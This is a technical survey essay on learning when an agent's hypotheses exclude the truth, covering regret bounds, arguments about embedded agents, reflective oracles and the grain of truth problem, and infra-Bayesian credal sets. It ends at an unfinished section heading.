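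Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability. The first is that the posterior can oscillate forever. The agent's probabilities may also be miscalibrated, so that events it considers 70 percent likely don't happen 70 percent of the time. For example, if the coin alternates, starting with heads, the learner with these two hypotheses gives heads a 68 percent chance before every even-numbered flip, but those flips all land tails. The agent's estimates of statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily bad, and so may its estimates of latent variables, which are quantities it infers but never observes. Finally, the agent may be wrong about what causes what.

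Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, show that a Bayesian learner with a false model, sorting examples into categories, can fail to settle on the best rule in its class, however many examples it sees. They accept that Bayesian inference was never designed for false models, but answer that people use it on them all the time because they often have no idea what process produced the noise in their data.

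### Why acting is harder than predicting

A forecaster sees how the coin lands whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. Suppose both of the player's hypotheses say that the right lever pays 20 percent of the time, and they differ only on whether the left lever pays 80 percent or 60 percent. In fact the left lever pays 60 percent of the time and the right lever 90 percent. The player will pull left every day, and its forecasts about the left lever will become very accurate, but it will miss out on 0.3 coins a day on average. Forcing it to try the right lever wouldn't help, because both hypotheses give a win there the same probability, so even a hundred wins in a row would leave their weights unchanged.

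Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that wrongly expects an action to turn out badly won't take it, and so may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. They report that AIXI's loss bound for predictions doesn't need realizability but that the existing optimality results for its actions do. One result is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its own prior, which is nearly true by definition. The other is for a version of AIXI that uses Thompson sampling, meaning it picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts as if it were true. This version eventually does well in any environment that a program with access to random numbers could produce.

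Traps, like the lever that permanently jams the machine, can make an agent fail even when the true hypothesis is in its prior. Kosoy gives an example with two environments and two actions, where the regret is easy to calculate. In the first environment, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of −1 forever, and action B leads to a state that gives +1 forever. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence about which environment it is in.

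Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p. Over T steps its regret is 2pT in the first environment and 2(1 − p)T in the second. These add up to 2T, so at least one is T or more. Every policy therefore has regret that grows linearly with time in at least one of the environments, and no useful regret bound is possible for a class that contains both. Learning theorists often avoid the problem by dividing time into episodes that each start afresh, so that the effects of a mistake end with the episode.

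### Competing with the nearest hypothesis

The standard response to non-realizability is agnostic learning, in which the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best member of its class without assuming that the class contains the truth. Kosoy writes the kind of regret bound one would want in reinforcement learning as

Reg(T) = o(T) + T × inf d(μ, μ*).

Here μ* is the true environment, μ ranges over the agent's hypotheses and d measures the distance between environments, so "inf d(μ, μ*)" is the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis. The term o(T) is any term that grows more slowly than T, so after dividing by T, the average loss per step is, in the long run, at most the distance to the nearest hypothesis. If that distance is zero, this is an ordinary regret bound. If it is 0.02 coins, the player may keep losing 20 coins every thousand days.

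Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, proved a bound of this kind for tasks divided into episodes. Their agent estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of d numerical features of the situation. It works backwards from the end of the episode, because the value of an action now is the immediate reward plus the best value at the next step. Even if the agent's estimates for the next step are weighted sums of the features, the values calculated from them for the current step may not be. The inherent Bellman error, written I, is the largest error the agent can make by replacing those values with the nearest weighted sum.

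With the same number of features at each step, the regret of their algorithm over K episodes of H steps is at most

H × d × √K + H × √d × I × K,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The first term becomes negligible per episode as K grows, but the second does not. Zanette and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on every problem of this kind. With 100 features, ten steps and an I of 0.001, the second term comes to 0.1 per episode, on a scale where no policy's value exceeds 1.

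The agent has to know I in advance. Zanette and colleagues left open whether the algorithm could be implemented efficiently when episodes have more than one step. The bound is also vacuous once I reaches about 1/√d, because it then allows the maximum possible loss.

Later work has not removed the linear term in general. It appears in the regret bound of *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), scaled by the inherent Bellman error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related lower bound for learning a reward function from a fixed dataset. For every learner, some true reward forces a regret with one part that shrinks as the data grow and another that remains however much data there is. The part that remains depends on how far the true reward lies from the class.

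*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound whose linear term depends on the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 would contribute 0.01 per round, before other factors. This is a better result for a different problem, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier lower bound. The agent is penalized for departing from a given reference policy, as is common in training language models, and is compared with the best policy under the same penalty. The bound also grows as the penalty gets weaker.

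Another approach restricts where the errors may lie. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) assumes that the model's error for each policy is at most a fixed fraction of that policy's shortfall from the best, so the model can be badly wrong about bad policies but must be nearly right about good ones. An agent can then learn efficiently with a widely studied type of model. It is hard to see how an agent with no true hypothesis could know in advance that its errors met this condition.

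The agent could also give up modelling the environment and look for the best policy in a given class. Earlier work had shown that this can take an unmanageable number of trials. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that it still can if the agent is able to return to any state it has already visited, even when the class contains an optimal policy. They found the same for an agent that can instead start from a well-chosen spread of states, but without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. For an agent that can do both, they found an efficient method that works in environments where a few hidden states generate all the observations and the starting states meet a further condition. An agent in the real world can seldom do either.

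Expert advice doesn't solve the problem either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound for a learner that can consult an expert whose policy is optimal but lies outside the learner's class. Even though the class contains another policy that is exactly as good, the number of questions the learner needs still grows with the complexity of the whole class.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) conclude that the agnostic problem in reinforcement learning is usually statistically intractable (no manageable amount of data is enough) and that good bounds exist only for very simple problems. They instead use partial hypotheses, which Kosoy proposed in 2018, and compare the learner's result with the best result that the true partial hypothesis can guarantee.

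## Must a small agent's prior leave out the truth?

The results about learners with no true hypothesis matter most if real agents can't avoid being such learners. Kosoy said on the AI alignment research podcast AXRP (2021) that they can't avoid it, because the real world is much more complex than any model could capture.

The argument behind this view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can hold a hypothesis only if the hypothesis fits within the agent's resources.
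2. No exact description of a world fits within the resources of an agent that is only a part of that world.
3. So the agent's hypotheses don't include an exact description of its world, and its prior gives the truth no weight.

There are four different reasons for believing the second premise, and writers often run them together:

- The size version is that the world has more parts than the agent can store.
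- The self-inclusion version is that the world contains the agent, so a model of the world has to contain a model of the agent, complete with the agent's own model of the world.
- The computation version is that working out what the world will do takes more computation than the agent has. This is Kosoy's irreflexivity.
- The diagonalization version is that the world can react to the agent's prediction by doing something else, so no prediction comes true.

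Demski and Garrabrant give at least three reasons why a small agent's prior may leave out the truth. Emmy, their example agent, is smaller than her world, an agent "can't fit inside its own head", and a map can change the territory it describes. Each claim needs its own test, because some can hold for an agent when others don't.

### Large worlds with short descriptions

A program of a few lines can print the first trillion digits of pi, so a computer with too little memory to hold the digits can still store the program that produces them.

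A whole world can have a short description too. In the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, each square of an endless grid is on or off, and a two-sentence rule determines how the squares change at each step. A small starting pattern and the rule together describe everything that will ever happen on the grid. If our universe has simple laws and began in a simple state, its exact description may also be short. Random events don't have to lengthen it, because a hypothesis that gives them the right probabilities counts as true.

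The agent would also have to know where in the world its observations come from, but storing that location takes little space. About 266 bits are enough to pick out one atom among 10^80, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The argument from size does work for worlds without such regularities. If each of n squares can be on or off independently of the others, there are 2^n possible arrangements, and no storage method that uses fewer than n bits can tell them all apart. So a world has to be both large and incompressible for its description not to fit in a small agent.

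### A program that contains its own source code

The self-inclusion version appears to lead to an infinite regress. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that modeled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, so its self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

But an agent doesn't have to store a second copy of itself if it can reconstruct one. The following instruction shows how:

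Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, including the quoted part. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, his second recursion theorem, which implies that a program for any task can also use its own complete source code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano point out in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) that two programs can even have each other's source code.

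An exact description of oneself can still be hard to use. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that has its own source code and the world's, and must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, and takes the five only if it can prove that this pays more. Given enough time, it finds a proof of "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing", so it takes the five.

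The proof is valid. The agent does not take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false condition counts as true. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. The agent picks the smaller bill even though its description of itself and its world is perfect.

### The cost of running a hypothesis

An agent can have a program without having the time to run it. Suppose an agent has one second to choose its next action and spends the whole second thinking. To predict that second by simulation, it would have to simulate every step of its own thinking, along with everything else in the world, before the second was over. This is impossible, because a program that completed a full simulation of itself before it finished would have to take more steps than it takes.

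Simulation isn't always necessary, however. A machine that adds the numbers from one to a billion, one at a time, takes about a billion steps, but anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can predict its answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. The computation version therefore needs the further assumption that the world, or at least some important part of it, has no such shortcuts.

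In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that for any reasonable time limit, there are problems that no program can solve within the limit but that some program can solve in somewhat more time. Their proof constructs a program that runs other programs and then gives a different answer from theirs. The slot machine that runs the player's decision rule and pays only for the lever the rule doesn't choose works the same way.

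By Vinge's principle, the decisions of a successor smarter than its builder probably have no shortcut either.

In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb uses irreflexivity to classify many settings as non-realizable, including the physical world, any environment that contains the hardware the agent runs on, and any situation in which agents model one another. If Omega, a powerful predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself.

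Gelb also applies the argument to self-modification. An agent that changes itself needs some model of itself, but irreflexivity implies that this model can't be perfect, so every setting that involves self-modification is non-realizable. Under the same heading, Gelb mentions an agent that creates a more intelligent successor.

The argument does not hold for every case of self-modification. A chess program that replaces itself with a program that always resigns can have an exact hypothesis about its successor and run it with very little computation. A quine has a perfect model of itself, if a complete description counts as a model. Gelb's conclusion follows if a model is something the agent runs and the new version needs at least as much computation as the agent has available. Most of the self-improvement cases that worry people meet these conditions, but not all self-modification does.

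A commenter on Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner needs to run its hypotheses at all. Imagine a function that takes a network of people and returns a number. The learner has two hypotheses about it:

- The number is the size of the largest clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else.
- The number is the size of the largest independent set, a group in which nobody knows anyone else.

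Both quantities are NP-hard to calculate, so a fast method for either would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. An efficient learner therefore can't run either hypothesis on large networks in general. But if the learner can choose the network, it can submit a network of ten people who all know each other. The largest clique in this network has ten members and the largest independent set has one, so a single answer identifies the true hypothesis. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity of the whole hypothesis class, and that the computation needed to run individual hypotheses can't determine it.

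Kosoy replied that this was true but "mostly immaterial". She argued that, outside contrived examples, a class that an agent can feasibly learn rarely contains hypotheses that the agent can't feasibly evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that people could in practice specify a class that an agent can feasibly learn and that contains an exact description of the real universe. People build learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the agent will need to know, and because hand-coding even what they do know would take too much work. The class therefore has to be very broad and mostly uninformative. The commenter's class has only two members because its inventor already knew what the candidates were.

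This reply is an unproven judgement about plausibility. Even in the example, the learner knows which rule is true after the query but still can't work out the right number for a difficult network of a thousand people. If its reward depended on that number, holding the true hypothesis would be little help.

### When the world reacts to the prediction

More memory or a faster processor could help with the obstacles so far, but not with diagonalization. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and intend to build the road so that the map is wrong. The mapmaker cannot draw an accurate map, however much they know and however long they think.

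In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and otherwise the mismatcher wins. Fallenstein and colleagues suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the matcher is going to choose heads, the mismatcher can predict this and choose tails. But the matcher can predict that too, and would choose tails instead. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting correctly. If each runs the other's code to find out what it will choose, neither ever finishes.

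Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, wouldn't solve this. Players who use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, so it can't answer questions about them. A stronger oracle could, but players who used that one would be beyond its reach too, and so on. Demski and Garrabrant treat games as a special case for this reason. The assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses can contradict itself in a game, whereas in machine learning it may be unrealistic but is usually at least consistent.

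This was already a well-known difficulty in economics. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players in an endlessly repeated game are Bayesian, and each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability (a "grain of truth"), their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The theorem is useful only if players can hold such beliefs. Showing that they can is called the grain of truth problem, and it requires finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategy for a player who believes the opponents' strategies come from that class.

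Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to illustrate how fragile the small solutions are. In each round, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. One class of strategies contains all those that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A Bayesian player who expects the opponent to use one of these will end up using one too, so two such players each have a prior that includes the other's strategy. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, a Bayesian player's best strategy is no longer in the class. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

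### An oracle that can answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way out by letting some answers be random. They define a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can use the same device. The programs can also flip coins. A question consists of a program M and a probability p, and asks whether the chance that M outputs 1 is greater than p. For a program that is certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are:

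- If the chance is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the chance is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose between them at random.

For example, a program designed to contradict the oracle can query it on whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. q can't be less than one half, because the program's chance of outputting 1 would then be greater than one half, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making q equal to 1. Nor can q be greater than one half, because the oracle would then have to answer no every time, making q equal to 0. So q must be one half. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which leaves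 the oracle free to answer at random.

The same thing happens in matching pennies. Let x be the probability that the matcher chooses heads and y the probability that the mismatcher does, and let a win be worth 1. Heads is then worth y to the matcher, and tails is worth 1 − y. In the design by Fallenstein and colleagues, each player refers to a small program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2.

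The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half, and chooses heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. For the matcher, the formula equals y, so it chooses heads if y is greater than one half. For the mismatcher, the formula equals 1 − x, so it chooses heads if x is less than one half.

If y were greater than one half, the matcher would always choose heads, the mismatcher would then always choose tails, and y would be 0. If y were less than one half, both players' choices would be reversed and y would be 1. So y must be exactly one half, and the same reasoning gives the same value for x. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and its randomness comes from the oracle.

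Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle follows the rules for all questions at once. They also showed that in any game between players of this design, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows the rules on the players' questions. Standard game theory lists the players at the start and treats them differently from everything else, whereas here an opponent is part of the program that describes the world, just as a rock is.

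The player at the predicting slot machine could use a similar trick. If the player chooses a lever by flipping a fair coin that the machine can't see, the copy inside the machine has to flip a coin of its own. Each lever then pays half the time, which is a hypothesis that even a very small agent can hold.

### A grain of truth about one's equals

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a prior for agents that learn. Their hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with coin flips and one fixed reflective oracle can produce. Some programs never produce an output, and for these the oracle settles how to share out the missing probability. The argument then goes as follows:

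1. Give every environment in the class a weight, for example by the length of its program, as AIXI does. The weighted average of all of them, which the agent uses for its predictions, is itself in the class.
2. For every environment in the class, a program with the oracle can carry out an optimal policy. It asks the oracle which action is worth more, and if there is a tie the oracle may answer at random.
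3. So a program with the oracle can also carry out the best policy for an agent that predicts with the weighted average.
4. So a world that contains other agents of this kind is one that a program with the oracle can produce. It is in the class, and the prior gives it a positive weight.

Unlike AIXI, every such agent therefore has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power". In principle, an agent can have an exact hypothesis about a world that contains its equals, even though those equals are reasoning about the agent.

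No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approach one in the limit. At stage k, the program assigns probabilities to the possible answers to the first k questions, using multiples of 1/2^k. It tests them by running the programs in those questions for k steps, and returns to an earlier stage if it can't find a consistent set of answers. The answers eventually settle, but nobody can tell how close they are to their final values at any given stage.

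An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth can still play badly. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always chooses heads. The matcher could win every round by always choosing heads, and the mismatcher could win every round by learning the matcher's pattern. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability to a world in which any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. Neither agent ever deviates, so neither learns that the danger isn't real. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches one.

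In 2025, two of the earlier paper's three authors returned to the problem with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the earlier paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, because it concentrated on agents that don't know the game. They supply the missing construction, a single strategy in the class that gives every other strategy in the class some weight. Bayesian players who use it to predict one another in a known repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care very little about later rounds come to choose heads about half the time.

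Economists had published several proofs that such a solution was impossible, and Wyeth and colleagues explain why these don't apply. John Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only picks actions the randomizing strategy would pick with more than some minimum probability.

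The oracle class doesn't meet this condition. We can number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for program t's action and then takes the opposite one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so in the round with that program's number, it picks an action to which the opposing strategy gives zero probability.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued instead that if nature adds a small random amount to each payoff, two actions will almost never be worth exactly the same, so rational players will have no reason to randomize. In matching pennies, players who don't randomize must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it can't include perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle's treatment of programs that never halt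 affects the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is sound for an ideal oracle, but an agent that could only approximate the oracle might not get exact ties.

### Agents that predict themselves

In these constructions, an agent's hypotheses cover the rest of the world, including the other agents, but not its own policy. Two recent projects extend the agent's beliefs to its own policy.

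Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and uses those beliefs instead of explicit planning. Wyeth's announcement, *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, presents this as a step towards an embedded version of AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by including the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes both the agent, including how it learns, and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own next action in the same way as its next observation. The prior covers every computable universe and gives more weight to simpler ones, and reflective oracles again ensure that it contains a grain of truth.

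Such a prior connects an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about others. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it gets more weight. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates, whereas classical game theory recommends defecting.

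Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind, if they have a grain of truth, settle close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. This is a counterexample to the self-inclusion version of the argument, because the agent is part of its universe and its prior contains that universe.

### What the oracle costs

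The biggest drawback of reflective oracles, which Demski and Garrabrant point out, is that agents with them need unlimited processing power and are assumed to be logically omniscient. A program can approach the oracle in the limit, but its answers may still be wrong when an agent's deadline comes.

All the agents also have to use the same oracle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, so each has a reflective oracle that leads to it. Two agents who share an oracle that leads to either one will pass safely, but if one agent's oracle leads it to keep left and the other's leads it to keep right, they will collide.

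In the forum post *attacking the grain of truth problem using bayes savage*, Kosoy objects that reflective oracles "cheat" by choosing an equilibrium for every possible game in advance. Real agents would need some bounded substitute for the oracle. She expects many different substitutes to exist, and sees no reason why agents with different ones should get any substantial guarantee when they meet. She thinks a more realistic theory would include some kind of negotiation. Wyeth and colleagues accept part of this objection. They describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, and they call their equilibrium result natural only to the extent that giving the players a common oracle is.

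The theorem covers only equally powerful agents, which is its most important restriction for the problem of succession. Leike and colleagues proved that a reflective oracle that a program can approach in the limit can't also serve as a halting oracle. A successor that could settle every halting question, and acted on the answers, would therefore fall outside its parent's hypothesis class. A merely faster successor would be inside the class, but only because the theory already gives every agent unlimited time, so the successor couldn't work out anything that its parent couldn't.

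The builder of the faster player at the slot machine does not have that option, and the computation version of the argument still applies to agents like this player. The argument requires three conditions: the agent has limited time, a hypothesis counts as held only if the agent can get predictions from it in that time, and the world contains something that no shortcut can predict exactly in that time. Under these conditions, no hypothesis in the agent's prior is exactly true. The second condition is a choice about what holding a hypothesis means. Kosoy's reply to the clique example supports this choice, because the hypotheses that a practical learner can use are nearly always ones it can run.

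This version is about relative computing power, so what falls outside the prior depends on how much power the agent has. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, considers a learning algorithm that works well only in realizable settings. With enough computing power, a human mind becomes realizable for the algorithm, while the world at large is still far from realizable. The algorithm could then learn to imitate a human, and so indirectly gain reasoning that works in non-realizable settings. The human would have no exact model of the larger machine, just as an agent that builds a successor with more computing power than its own has no exact model of that successor.

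## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses: sets of probability distributions in place of single ones

An agent that can't compute an exact hypothesis about its world can still hold a true hypothesis that leaves some things open. For example, "the left lever pays at least 60 percent of the time" can be true of a slot machine far too complicated for the player to simulate. A single probability distribution can't express this hypothesis, because it gives every event a definite probability, including events the player knows nothing about. The player can instead use the set of all distributions that give a win on the left lever a probability of at least 0.6, with the hypothesis that the true distribution is in the set.

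Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and acting with hypotheses of this kind. The sets themselves are much older.

### Urns and worst cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes George Boole, who in 1854 thought it unphilosophical to put a number on the strength of an expectation. Later writers replaced the number with a set of probability functions. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions and together represent one person's beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. The usual name for the field, imprecise probability, goes back at least to Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

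In infra-Bayesianism, a credal set has to be convex and closed. Convex means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of rain from 0.3 to 0.45.

Choosing an action using a set of probability distributions requires a decision rule. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) supplies one, starting from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but the subject doesn't know how many of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Within each urn, people tend not to mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability distribution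 fits these preferences, because black and red from urn B would each need a probability below one half, and the two probabilities must sum to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the subject has too little information to form a single prior about urn B, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set covers every possible mixture of balls, a bet on urn B is worth $0 at worst, compared with $50 for a bet on urn A. If the subject learned that urn B held at least 30 balls of each colour, the worst-case value of a bet on urn B would rise to $30.

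They proved that preferences follow this rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. Most of the axioms are standard. The most distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either. Someone who flips a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on red from urn B has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn holds. They may therefore prefer the coin flip to either bet, even if they are indifferent between the bets, which standard expected utility theory doesn't allow.

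The philosophers and economists who developed these ideas were mostly worried about thin evidence. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of precise probabilities think that people fail to have them only because they lack computing power and self-knowledge. Defenders of imprecision answer that even an ideal reasoner might lack precise beliefs when the evidence is poor. Kosoy uses credal sets because computing power is limited. Defenders of precise probabilities treat that limit as a human failing, but it is permanent for any agent smaller than its world.

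Kosoy said on AXRP that when she began, she had probably heard the general idea of using sets of distributions but had not read much about it. Adam Shimi writes in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), a guide to the theory, that she and Appel learned of Walley's book only after finishing most of the research.

### Learning one feature of a sequence

The first version of the idea dealt only with prediction. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) considers an endless sequence of bits, grouped in pairs, in which the second bit of each pair repeats the first. The first bit of each pair may follow any rule, or none that a forecaster could work out. She argues that a good forecaster should still learn the simple part of the pattern, which is the repetition.

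Kosoy calls a hypothesis of this kind an incomplete model, which is a convex set of probability distributions over sequences. The forecaster starts with a possibly infinite list of such models. Kosoy proved that a forecasting method exists whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution, and there may be several. In the example, the forecaster becomes certain that each second bit will match its partner, whatever it expects of the first bits.

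The proof treats the forecast as the prices in a betting market, a method Kosoy adapted from logical induction. Suppose a ticket pays one coin if the next pair matches, and the forecaster prices it at 0.8. If every pair matches, a gambler who buys one ticket per pair gains 0.2 coins each time, and the profit would grow without limit if the price stayed there. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and that this bounds each gambler's profit. So the price of the ticket has to approach one coin. For each model on the list, she constructs gamblers who, if the model is true, are sure to profit from a forecast that conflicts with it.

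The result holds even if an adversary who can see the forecasts chooses everything the model leaves open. For example, the adversary could always set the first bit of each pair to the value the forecaster thought less likely. This strategy defeats every predictor of the first bit, but the forecaster would still learn that the second bit repeats it.

Incomplete models can also describe uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose a sensor has three possible readings, and 30 percent of the time it ignores its surroundings and gives one of them uniformly at random. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1. A model with only that constraint is true whatever the sensor is pointed at.

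The convergence is weaker than the merging that Blackwell and Dubins proved for a prior with a grain of truth. How far ahead the forecasts become reliable depends on how the forecaster is set up. Kosoy also did not consider how much computation the method would take. In addition, a forecaster only has to predict, not act.

### Every second bit is zero

In 2020 Appel began a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models, which grew into five months of joint work and a long series of essays. Appel and Kosoy wanted guarantees for an agent that acts, but in the existing theory they found few that hold when none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Even for a Bayesian who only observes, the best result they found was Shalizi's, which assumes that the world is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern in the long run. Kosoy objected on AXRP that the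 physical world will do this only at its heat death, after everything interesting has happened.

She also diagnosed what goes wrong without such assumptions: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." Because of irreflexivity, all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses require little computation. Its prior therefore assigns probability one to the world requiring little computation too, and no evidence can change that.

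Her alternative starts with the hypothesis that, in an endless sequence of bits, the even-numbered bits are all 0 and the others may be anything. The credal set for this hypothesis contains every distribution under which the even-numbered bits are all 0 with probability one. The set is convex because any weighted average of two such distributions also gives this event probability one.

Now suppose that the odd-numbered bits record which computer programs eventually stop, so that the nth odd-numbered bit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can print this list, so no computable hypothesis describes the world exactly. But the credal set includes the distribution that gives this one sequence probability one, so the hypothesis is true. The agent only has to work out what follows from the even-numbered bits being 0, without finding that distribution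 or computing anything about it.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why an ordinary Bayesian couldn't just average all the distributions in the set. Kosoy replied that the average would again assign definite probabilities to the bits the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. One natural average, for example, treats each odd-numbered bit as a fair coin flip. An agent that believed this would pay 0.4 coins for a ticket that pays one coin if bit 101 is 0. If somebody who knew the sequence chose which tickets to sell, the agent could lose 0.4 coins every time.

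The same ticket is worth nothing when judged by its lowest expected value in the credal set, because some distributions in the set make bit 101 certain to be 1. A ticket that pays if bit 101 is 1 is also worth nothing, but the two tickets together are worth one coin, since one of them must pay. A pair of bets is always worth the sum of their separate values under a single distribution, but it can be worth more under a credal set, for the same reason that a coin flip helps with urn B.

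The charge of dogmatism is much stronger against an agent that acts than against one that only predicts, because AIXI's loss bound for predictions holds even in an uncomputable world.

### Murphy picks the distribution

When the agent can act, each member of a hypothesis is an environment, and a policy together with an environment gives a distribution over histories. The value of policy π under hypothesis C is

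V(π, C) = min over μ in C of E[U | π, μ],

where U is the agent's utility and E[U | π, μ] is its expected value when policy π meets environment μ. The agent chooses the policy with the highest V. Appel and Kosoy describe this as a game against "Murphy", who sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment in C that is worst for it. Murphy is only a way of talking about the minimum in the formula. The real environment may be quite friendly, in which case the agent does better than V.

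Suppose the player's hypothesis is that on any given day the left lever pays with a probability of at least 0.6 and the right lever with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. In the worst case, always pulling left earns an average of 0.6 coins a day and always pulling right earns 0.2, so the player pulls left. If the left lever really pays 75 percent of the time, the player collects 0.75 coins a day on average.

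Planning for the worst case need not paralyze an infra-Bayesian agent, even though almost any action could end in disaster. The agent has many hypotheses and gives each a prior weight, as an ordinary Bayesian does. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected payoff within each hypothesis and then averages the results by weight. Suppose the player gives 95 percent to the hypothesis about the levers and 5 percent to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen, including a machine that never pays. Always pulling left is worth 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57, and always pulling right is worth 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.19. The second hypothesis lowers both values but doesn't affect the choice, because its worst case is zero whatever the player does. If the player had merged the two hypotheses into one set, every policy would have had a worst case of zero.

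A set of environments contains some detail that makes no difference to predictions or decisions. For example, a hypothesis might contain one machine that never pays and another that always pays. Adding a third that pays only for the left lever can't change any prediction or decision about a single pull, because it behaves exactly like the second machine if the player pulls left and exactly like the first if the player pulls right. Appel and Kosoy therefore define a hypothesis more abstractly, as a rule that maps each policy to the set of distributions over histories that might result from it.

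### Omega's bet

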